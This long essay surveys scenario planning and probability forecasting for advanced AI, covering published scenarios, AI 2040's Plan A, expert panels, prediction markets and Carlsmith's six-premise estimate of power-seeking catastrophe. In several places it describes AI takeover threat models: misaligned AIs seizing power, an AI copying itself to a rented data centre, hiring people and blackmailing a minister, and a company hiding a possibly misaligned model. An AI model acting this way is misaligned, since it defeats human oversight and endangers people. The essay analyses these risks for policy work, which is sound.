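The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has described following these steps for AI. Its team began with 25 uncertainties that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty, then looked for those that were as independent of each other as possible. They dropped public backlash because it matters mainly by making other things, such as a treaty, more likely, and job losses because these mostly follow from what AI can do. Nine yes-or-no questions remained, including whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast, whether anyone knew how to align very capable AI, and whether at least 20 countries and regions had agreed to binding limits. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

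The team then struck out four kinds of future:

- **A clear leader and a close race, without a treaty.** No developer can be a year ahead of everyone if the best American company is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. (The exception is a Chinese leader. Read literally, the definitions allow for one, so this rule also removes the future in which China is far ahead.)
- **An arms race without automated AI research.** The team thought governments wouldn't make AI a security priority unless it was speeding up its own development.
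- **Unsolved alignment without automated AI research.** They considered misalignment less of a concern if AI stayed less capable.
- **Powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale.** They thought this was plausible but less useful to policymakers than a future with misuse, and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios down.

These rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced those to about ten, the most they had expected readers to take in, by grouping similar futures and choosing the groups that seemed most relevant to policy. The final set therefore depended more on the team's judgement than on the rules against contradictions.

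Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The arms race had originally led to war, but reviewers suggested that the two powers might settle into a long standoff instead, so the team kept both endings. In July 2025 Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, published five scenarios, each with two endings:

| Scenario | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
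| Plateau | AI runs short of good training data and settles into narrow uses | Investors leave, but cheap and useful tools spread | Hackers use a powerful open model after others remove its safeguards |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents and dominate the market | Digital workers bring growth but leave human workers behind | Governments can no longer challenge the companies |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Progress continues under tight control | Competition starts up again |
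| Arms race | The US and China pour state money into AI | China invades Taiwan and chip supplies suffer | The rivals settle into a long standoff |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | People grow rich but lose influence | Misaligned AIs seize power in 2032 |

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* draws five lessons from the scenarios. AI may speed up its own development until people can't oversee it. AI will disrupt society even if progress slows. Safeguards that depend on human feedback may fail as AI becomes more capable. Whoever controls the chips, models and data centres could become very powerful, which is a particular worry for the EU. And countries that want the benefits of open models need strong defences against their misuse.

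The advice about open models illustrates the method. In the happier Plateau ending, open models keep prices low and help make AI widely available. In the other ending, criminals use one to overwhelm shops and local governments with ransomware. A government can still pay for better cybersecurity without knowing which ending it will get, because cybercrime rises in both.

The claim about disruption is harder to support with the scenarios. The Centre decided not to say how likely any of them was, yet its summary describes futures without disruption as "unlikely". None of the scenarios ends uneventfully, but that isn't evidence for the claim, because the team chose which endings to write. The Centre argues that existing AI could transform work and culture. That may be true, but the argument would be just as strong without the scenarios.

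### Deciding which futures deserve preparation

An ideal policy would work in every future. Most policies work in some and fail in others, and Convergence Analysis accepts that planners must then judge which futures are more likely. Some try to avoid this by choosing the action that would leave them least disappointed in the worst case. Suppose a government can afford either a huge data centre or better cyber defences, and its advisers score each out of ten in three futures:

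| | AI stalls | AI spreads steadily | AI takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Cyber defences | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The government could end up five points worse off by choosing the data centre over the defences, but at most three points worse off by doing the reverse. A cautious planner therefore picks the defences, without estimating how likely each scenario is.

Now an adviser adds a fourth future, in which foreign suppliers cut the country off from AI. The data centre scores ten there and the defences score two, so choosing the defences could now leave the government eight points worse off. The same rule picks the data centre, although nobody has asked whether the chance of a cut-off is 30% or 0.1%. The planner still used probabilities when deciding which futures to include in the table, as the Centre did when it ruled out an arms race without automated research.

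Planners have a good answer to demands for precise forecasts, which is that they need only a rough probability, and only if it could change the decision. With the original three futures, the data centre has the higher expected score only if steady progress has a better than 62.5% chance. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 50% can therefore still agree on the defences.

### Testing one plan at a time

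A planner can also start with the policy and look for a future in which it works. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, calls this scenario scrutiny in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Supporters of a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious weakness, though a policy that passes this test may still be bad. The team compares the story to a blueprint in a bid for a construction contract. The client can reasonably insist on seeing one, even though it doesn't guarantee that the firm wins the job.

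The writer of a scenario mainly keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story has already done whatever best serves their interests. For example, one proposal is to retrain office workers when AI replaces them. They move into manual work, or into jobs where customers want a human. But the companies now have AI that can do research, so they use it to improve robots, and the manual jobs start to disappear too. Retraining helped after earlier inventions because the machines couldn't also do the new jobs.

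The AI Futures Project also considers strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if the company was careful. When staff in AI 2027 begin to suspect Agent-4, their company can keep using it and risk losing control, or stop using it and let a Chinese competitor two months behind take the lead. Stopping would also mean giving up an AI that makes the company's research 50 times as fast. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, because no court would be left to award damages after an AI takeover, and losing the race would cost the company far more than most lawsuits.

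Even in that story, liability might have prevented some risky products earlier on. It also makes more sense for people who worry mainly about criminals misusing AI, since the courts would still exist afterwards. The team accepts both points, and suggests that supporters of modest laws ask how much they would have to change their expected future before the law made a difference. That is a sensible question, but it is partly about probability, so a policy can fail the test simply because the tester expects a different future from its supporters.

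The most persuasive example comes from the team's own drafts. They wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Neither government would trust the other, so each would need a way to verify the pause, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The team went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also changed their real policy priorities. An essay in favour of a pause could have mentioned verification as one requirement among many, but a story with dates makes it hard to miss that if the technology takes two years to develop, someone has to start at least two years before the deal depends on it.

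The team admits that writing a scenario can make its authors too confident in it, and that readers can focus too much on details that don't matter. It recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, so a planner who follows this advice needs a set of scenarios rather than just one.

### Letting other people make the next move

In a tabletop exercise, each participant makes the decisions for one role, so a single author doesn't have to guess what everyone in the story would do. One person might play the American president, others the Chinese leader and the heads of two AI companies, and another the AIs. An organiser describes the situation, the players choose their moves, and the organiser works out the results and starts the next round.

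Suppose the head of one company learns that its best AI may be misaligned. She wants to keep her lead, so she says nothing. Her rival hears about it from a former employee and tells the president, who is facing an election and orders an audit. The Chinese leader sees a chance to catch up and doubles his budget. Each player responds to the previous move according to what they want, without anyone choosing the path in advance. The AI Futures Project says its exercise is useful partly because players follow the incentives of their roles, so the resulting scenarios seldom depend on someone ignoring an obvious opportunity.

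But the path also depends on who is playing. Suppose a slowdown needs three players to agree, and the organiser has invited AI safety researchers who would each agree 80% of the time. If they decide independently, the game ends in a slowdown 51% of the time. If the officials they represent would each agree only 40% of the time, the real chance is about 6%. Running a hundred more games with similar players would make the 51% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 6%. Former diplomats or business executives might play the same roles quite differently, and the organiser can swap players to see how much the choice matters.

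The list of roles can distort the result too. If nobody plays the courts or the trade unions, they will act only when the organiser remembers them. Players also face none of the real consequences of their decisions, such as the donors a president may lose by ordering an audit.

One reader of the essay on scenario scrutiny doubted that incentives were the right place to start. He thought a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy a great deal without changing either country's interests. A human player can take offence, which is harder to include in a table of incentives, but an AI researcher may not take offence at the same things as a president.

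### AI 2040: a recommendation in story form

In July 2026 the same team published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario for a whole strategy. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027, among its six authors. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains its main rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the American government makes only good choices, and everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

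At the start of the story the world is heading for an intelligence explosion that would produce superintelligence in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner offers China a deal that neither side could easily break without being caught:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for the enormous data centres that house most of them. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5%.
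3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can check what the other is doing.
4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it in both countries at the same time.

AI companies also have to publish almost everything about their research except the model weights. In the mid-2030s development stops at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. People keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Despite this slowdown, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most people live on a dividend from the AI economy.

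The authors don't recommend an open-ended pause because they expect the deal to weaken. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. China might also have hidden the missing 1.5% of its chips, and the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade to build a decisive military AI with them. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train over time. The plan still allows the pause to continue if nobody has solved alignment by 2040.

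Most of the political criticism concerns the deal itself. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. China gets access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. If the United States insisted on keeping its lead, Beijing would see the deal as a way to hold China back.

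This is a serious problem for a plan that its authors offer as a stress test. They made themselves find reasons for China to sign, such as fear of losing control of AI and being behind in the race. They didn't have to find equally good reasons for Washington, because they assumed the US would act wisely. Any recommendation has to assume that somebody follows it, and it is reasonable to describe what would happen if they did, but a story written this way can't show that there are terms both governments would accept.

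Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, calls the plan politically naive and also dislikes the format. He says it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, and that a detailed story blurs the line between what its authors expect and what they want. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says they found it very difficult to make a scenario favour an outcome and stay coherent, because ideas they liked kept contradicting other parts of the plan. They expect China to agree because it would otherwise fall further behind as AI becomes more powerful. They concede that they should have separated description from recommendation more clearly, though they wrote a supplement on their assumptions partly for that purpose.

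Their reply about coherence convincingly answers part of Krier's criticism. A story without contradictions is harder to write than he suggests, as the missing verification technology showed. But he also objected to the choice of assumptions, and a coherent story can start from very unlikely ones.

Another critic applied the team's own method, which assumes that everyone follows their incentives. In a comment on the announcement, this reader asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story. Voters are alarmed, the companies are enormously powerful, and candidates are competing to offer dramatic solutions, so at least one candidate should promise a takeover. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues instead that the plan details how governments would see what every chip is doing, but includes almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow.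 One of the plan's authors replied in a comment that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency would be a large improvement even if governments had to muddle through the rest case by case.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tells people who say that America or China would never make the deal that they should work on an alternative if they are right. This is a fair challenge to critics who share his view of the danger, but it doesn't make the deal any more likely. His stronger argument is that Washington's response to a powerful new AI model earlier in 2026 would have sounded fantastical a few months before it happened. Alexander thinks that governments in a crisis adopt whatever plausible plan is available, so it makes sense to have one ready while it still looks unrealistic.

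In the story, nothing important happens until the United States and China reach their deal. Kokotajlo has since reconsidered that order, and told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that serious American regulation should probably come first. Many Americans want regulation whatever China does, and he thinks China would be more likely to join a system that was already working.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks verification and transparency would still be worth having if governments carried out only part of the plan, or did it badly. For instance, equipment that monitors data centres could help a government check on its own companies. But a scheme for sharing out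 the wealth of the 2030s would be much less useful unless most of the earlier chapters come true.

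## The view that forecasts need explicit probabilities

Readers can't tell from the story of AI 2040 that its authors give the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. Formal forecasters think every serious claim about the future should come with a probability. Without one, readers don't know which events in a story the author would bet on, and they can't score the author's accuracy afterwards. The author can take credit if the events happen and say it was only a scenario if they don't.

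Words such as "likely" can't replace explicit probabilities, because people mean different things by them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

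If one member of a team writes down 20% and another writes 80%, they find out that they disagree. They can then look for the reason, average their answers, or compare their Brier scores over many questions. The number also helps people outside the team, such as an official who would act on a 10% chance of disaster but not on a 1% chance. A stated probability can still be wrong, and a wild guess written as a percentage looks as exact as a careful estimate.

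### Panels, platforms and trend models

Some forecasters ask experts for estimates. In the Delphi technique, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. They can do this anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the technique to AI developers.

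In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 forecasters worked through four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to predict accurately and to give persuasive reasons. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records on earlier questions. At the end, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI.

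The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed, and when this would happen if it did.

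The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. To remove the condition, we have to multiply by 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 40%, and the chance by 2065 is about 60%, so the halfway point falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

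The question is also partly about the panel, since the panelists' own opinion decides the answer. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier question of this kind led the institute to revise its report after readers noticed that it had confused predictions about AI with predictions about how panelists would judge AI. Someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will call progress "rapid" might answer 25%, but that answer doesn't mean there is a 25% chance that progress will be rapid.

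A panel's median also doesn't show how much its members disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts. Suppose half of a panel centre their forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, and everyone has a standard deviation of ten years. Disagreement and individual uncertainty then each contribute a variance of 100, so the panel as a whole has a standard deviation of about fourteen years. A reader who asked only one of these experts would get too narrow a range, possibly centred on the wrong decade.

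Prediction platforms let anyone take part. Metaculus combines the forecasts of many users and keeps a public record of how accurate they were. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. These platforms respond to news much faster than annual surveys do. The median Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

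Prediction markets work less well for distant events because traders have to wait for their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then, and everyone agrees that the chance is 60%. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, they would pay only about 23 cents for the contract today, so reading its price as a probability would greatly understate the chance of AGI. Bets on human extinction have a worse problem, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings if it happened.

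Trend models start from something measurable and extend it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four to six times a year since 2010. Suppose AGI needs a thousand times as much computing power as today's largest training run. At fivefold annual growth, developers would reach that level in a little over four years. If money or electricity ran short and growth fell to 1.5 times a year, they would need seventeen years. If AGI needs a million times as much, both times double.

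Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI roughly as important as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model (2020) estimated this from the computing capacity of the human brain, but estimates of that capacity differ by several orders of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI instead used the rate at which AI performance improves with computing power. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch's default settings produced a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median of 2036. Those settings extended past trends and were not the considered view of Epoch's staff.

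A model like this usually gets its probabilities by drawing thousands of possible values for each input and calculating a date from each set. The 70% is the share of those dates that fall before 2050, so it is conditional on the model's structure being right. If a forecaster gives the structure a 60% chance of being right, and puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 30% if it is wrong, the overall forecast should be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%.

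The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizons to decide how much its model requires. The milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is more precise than AGI, but no company is likely to face that choice, so somebody will still have to judge whether AI has reached the milestone.

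### Forecasting something that has never happened

Because AGI has no precedent, a forecast based on past cases depends almost entirely on which cases count as similar. Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines for about seventy years. If each year counts as one failed attempt, Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures at 1/(n + 2), gives 1 in 72 for next year and about 22% over the next twenty years. Someone else might compare AGI to farming and the Industrial Revolution, two transformations in about 10,000 years, and get 0.4% over the same twenty years. Neither calculation uses any facts about present-day AI.

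A good track record would help us choose between forecasters, but nobody has one for AGI. Metaculus is well calibrated on short-term questions with clear answers. Sarma and colleagues point out that this calibration may not carry over to a vague question about an unprecedented event decades away. They also see no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

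Definitions cause even larger differences. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labour", although the two sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the first milestone both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. Those are very different achievements. (Language models drafted most of the review. Its human researchers report that they corrected places where the drafts had mixed up distinct concepts, but they seem to have missed this one.)

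The review recommends distinguishing between when an AI first has an ability, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasting platforms need a test for AGI that somebody can apply. Their tests tend to be narrower than what people ordinarily mean by AGI, and therefore easier to pass, which probably makes their forecast dates earlier.

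In their review, Sarma and colleagues rate the move towards earlier forecasts as a highly robust signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models, but they give specific dates a low rating. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have been. The agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems because, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they could all be making the same mistake.

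The review finds that single teams built most of the influential models, and that hardly anyone has tried to reproduce or break them. It also finds that AI companies soon learn to do well on the tests forecasters use to measure progress, and that too few forecasts compare what would happen under different policies. Hearing that the chance of a serious accident is 20% without inspections and 8% with them tells an official what to do, which the 20% figure alone does not.

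Sarma and colleagues advise governments, for now, to treat AGI forecasts much as military planners treat scenarios, by preparing for whatever is plausible and serious instead of arguing over exact probabilities. This concedes a lot to scenario planners. The approach is reasonable when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2060, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on each danger, so some people have tried to put probabilities on the stories themselves.

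### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand their situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Then he divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

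| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
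| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The premises don't specify a company, year or weapon, so the 5% covers a large class of stories, including Christiano's account of influence-seekers and the story of Sable. It leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned AI seeking power, such as people using an obedient AI to do something terrible.

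Readers who disagree with an estimate can change it and recalculate the result. Someone who is sure that these systems will be possible by 2070 would replace 65% with 100%, which raises the result to about 8%. Someone who also doubles the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, gets about 16%. Two people who had argued about "AI risk" in general might find that they disagree about only one row of the table.

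Carlsmith's result is very sensitive to such changes, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for the premises. In May 2022, about a year after first releasing the report, he added that his own estimate had risen from 5% to above 10%, which is a small change compared with that range. The calculation shows how someone could reach 5%, but it gives weaker support for 5% being correct.

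The choice of premises also varies. For a closely related argument, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats having the wrong goals and seeking power as separate premises, and adds the claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

### Why a long chain can mislead

Suppose someone feels fairly unsure about each of three steps and gives each one 70%. The chance of all three is 34%. A friend then suggests dividing every step into two smaller ones. The person still feels fairly unsure, gives each of the six steps 70%, and gets 12%, even though nothing about the world has changed. To be consistent, they would need to give each smaller step about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7.

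Critics of long chains object that anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is Nate Silver's estimate in 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher than 50%.

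Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's third premise, which he gives a 40% chance, is that safe systems are much harder to build. His fourth is that very damaging power-seeking occurs, which he gives a 65% chance if the third is true. If the chance were only 5% when the third is false, the overall chance of this damage would be 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 5%, or 29%. Mistakenly using 29% instead of 65% for the fourth premise would give a final answer of 2.3%, less than half of Carlsmith's.

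Ignoring these connections can also make a story seem more probable than it is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a strict international treaty on AI and a 60% chance of an arms race. Multiplying them gives 12% for a story that contains both. But if a treaty would cut the chance of an arms race to 10%, the correct figure is 2%. In cross-impact analysis, another technique that Koessler and Schuett review, experts estimate how each event would affect the chances of the others.

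Using conditional probabilities corrects the arithmetic, but they are hard to judge. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, has to be judged on the assumption that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete loss of control less likely, but it would also mean that existing precautions had failed badly, which would make loss of control more likely. A forecaster has to decide which effect would be stronger in a world nobody has seen.

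Carlsmith wrote a version with only three premises to check whether the number of premises had affected his answer. It also gave about 5%. He didn't think this result was much protection against bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Comparing the two versions would be a better test if the numbers came from people who hadn't seen either version before.

### From one story to a class of stories

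Take a story in which an AI copies itself to a rented data centre, hires people online and blackmails a minister. Perhaps its chance of coming true is 0.1%. Now suppose researchers collect 300 different stories of AI takeover, each with the same 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them comes true depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the 300 stories | Chance that at least one comes true |
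|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 30% |
| They are independent | 26% |
| All need the same failure, which has a 5% chance, and are otherwise independent | 5% |
| They are one event, described in 300 ways | 0.1% |

We can add the probabilities of different stories only if no two of them can both come true. Stories usually overlap. One AI might both hack a bank and blackmail a minister, for example, and adding the probabilities of those two stories would count that history twice. The probability that at least one of two stories comes true is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both do. We could safely add the probabilities of complete histories of the world, since no two could both come true, but nobody writes those, and even a very detailed story leaves almost everything open.

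In the third row, the shared failure might be that developers don't notice that their AI is misaligned. If that happens, each story has a 2% chance, and at least one is almost certain to come true. The outcome is then fifty times as likely as any single story. But writing another 300 stories that depend on the same failure would add almost nothing, because the total can't rise above 5%. Researchers would learn more by studying the failure. Stories that don't depend on it, including ones nobody has written yet, could raise the total.

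Nate Soares reversed the usual argument in 2022. He called AI ruin "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause it. He argued that a good outcome requires a long chain of successes. Researchers have to solve the technical problem, the organisation that has the AI has to use it well, and conditions in the wider world have to allow it to succeed. If survival took six such steps, each with a 70% chance if the earlier ones had succeeded, humanity would have about a 12% chance of surviving.

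This is the same arithmetic that made disaster look unlikely, and it has the same weaknesses. A company careful enough to solve alignment is probably also more likely to use its AI well, so the later steps may be far more than 70% likely. There may also be several routes to safety, since alignment could turn out to be easy, or governments could stop the most dangerous projects before anyone had solved it. Someone who carelessly multiplied the steps for both outcomes would give disaster 12% and survival 12%, leaving 76% unaccounted for.

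Soares's argument succeeds only if every condition on his list is necessary, just as Carlsmith's succeeds only if his premises describe the main route to disaster. Carlsmith's table includes more than one route to survival. It assigns 35 percentage points to the possibility that nobody can build these systems by 2070, 13 to weak incentives, 31 to safe systems not being much harder to build, and about 15 to damage that stays below a trillion dollars or that people contain. We can add these figures because each excludes cases in which an earlier premise has already failed.

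### Dark Speculation

Carlsmith both constructed the argument and chose the probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving these two tasks to different people. They worry that risk analysts learn mostly from past disasters and so assume that nothing much worse can happen. With advanced AI, analysts may not even have a list of events to assign probabilities to.

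Their model is an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. One scenario described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium. It also specified the wind. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

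*Dark Speculation* turns this into a repeating procedure:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurance, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined disasters.
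5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

In the mathematical model behind this, catastrophes of each kind happen at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss from each kind is its rate multiplied by its average loss. Suppose AI-assisted frauds already happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, for a total of $100 million a year. One story describes an attack on a power grid, which the underwriters expect once in 50 years at a cost of $5 billion, adding $100 million a year. A second describes a poison attack on a subway, which they expect once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion, adding $200 million a year. The total is $400 million a year, four times what an analyst would get from past events alone.

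Expected losses can be added this way even if both disasters could happen in the same year. But the stories must describe separate kinds of event, or the agency will count some losses twice. The chance of a bomb at that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, so a useful frequency must cover a wider class of similar attacks, though the size of the loss depends on details such as the wind. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details the underwriters need. The American exercise doesn't settle this, because insurers mainly had to estimate losses, not frequencies.

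The paper proves that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will estimate a lower risk than the underwriters do, but the underwriters could be wrong. If they had overestimated the frequency of both imagined attacks by a factor of ten, the true total in the example would be $130 million a year. The estimate based only on past events would then be $30 million too low, and the agency's would be $270 million too high.

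Carpenter and colleagues consider underwriters who are too anxious. They argue that keeping them apart from the storytellers would help, because someone who didn't write a frightening story can read it sceptically. This is plausible, but in the model the result depends on assuming that underwriters correct extreme stories well. The most extreme stories could also dominate the yearly total. If the agency valued the end of civilisation at $1,000 trillion, a chance of one in 10,000 a year would add $100 billion to that total, while a chance of one in a million would add $1 billion. Nobody has the data to choose between those two frequencies.

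The paper acknowledges other gaps. Its model treats disasters as independent, but attackers may learn from one successful attack how to repeat it, and a failed power grid can bring down banks and transport. Storytellers may keep writing about the dangers they know best. A misaligned AI might read the published stories and do something that isn't in them, so the agency might have to keep some of them secret, although that would make its work harder for others to check.

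*Dark Speculation* reports no trial of the procedure. Nobody has shown that underwriters can estimate the frequency of AI disasters from stories, that separating the two groups improves their estimates, or that the combined total beats a simpler forecast. Carpenter and colleagues say that trying the idea is the best way to find out whether it is useless. A trial could begin with smaller accidents, such as an AI agent shutting down an online service for a day. If several of these happened every year, researchers could compare the underwriters' estimates with the actual number fairly soon.

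## The view that stories mislead, and the experiments that test it

Under the procedure in *Dark Speculation*, an underwriter reads a detailed story about a disaster and then estimates how often such disasters would happen. Sceptics doubt that people can do this well. When events follow naturally from one another in a story, readers feel as if they would do so in reality, so a good story can raise a reader's estimate even if it contains no evidence.

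Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that stories mislead in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), long before he co-wrote the story of Sable. He wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people replied more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated these stories more like history than prophecy, as if machines had already rebelled on some other planet and the only question was whether it would happen here too.

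Even a careful novelist has to choose one path through the future. No real author could write a story like Yudkowsky's parody, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each choice makes the story less probable, and a short title hides how many choices there were. If *The Matrix* settles only twenty yes-or-no questions about the future, it is one of more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰). Anyone who starts by debating whether the future will be like the film has skipped the work of ruling out the others.

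Knowing about the problem doesn't prevent it. In a discussion of brain implants, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel whose implants hadn't made him very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using details from a novel to defend a view about real technology.

His main targets were films, which nobody offers as forecasts. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, extends the complaint to a scenario that its authors did offer as a forecast. He argues that it substitutes literary technique for forecasting. In the story, data centres full of AIs produce artificial training data day and night, and Agent-2 gets smarter every day. Marcus objects that developers can make such data for mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but not for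 questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold. At another point the story moves to Washington, where the president has seen an early version of Agent-3, without explaining how anyone could build the system.

Marcus also calculates that if the story needs eight independent things to happen on time, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. He calls 5% generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that figure, which he chose for illustration. At 50% each, the chance would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. The gaps he found in the plot are better evidence for his view than this calculation.

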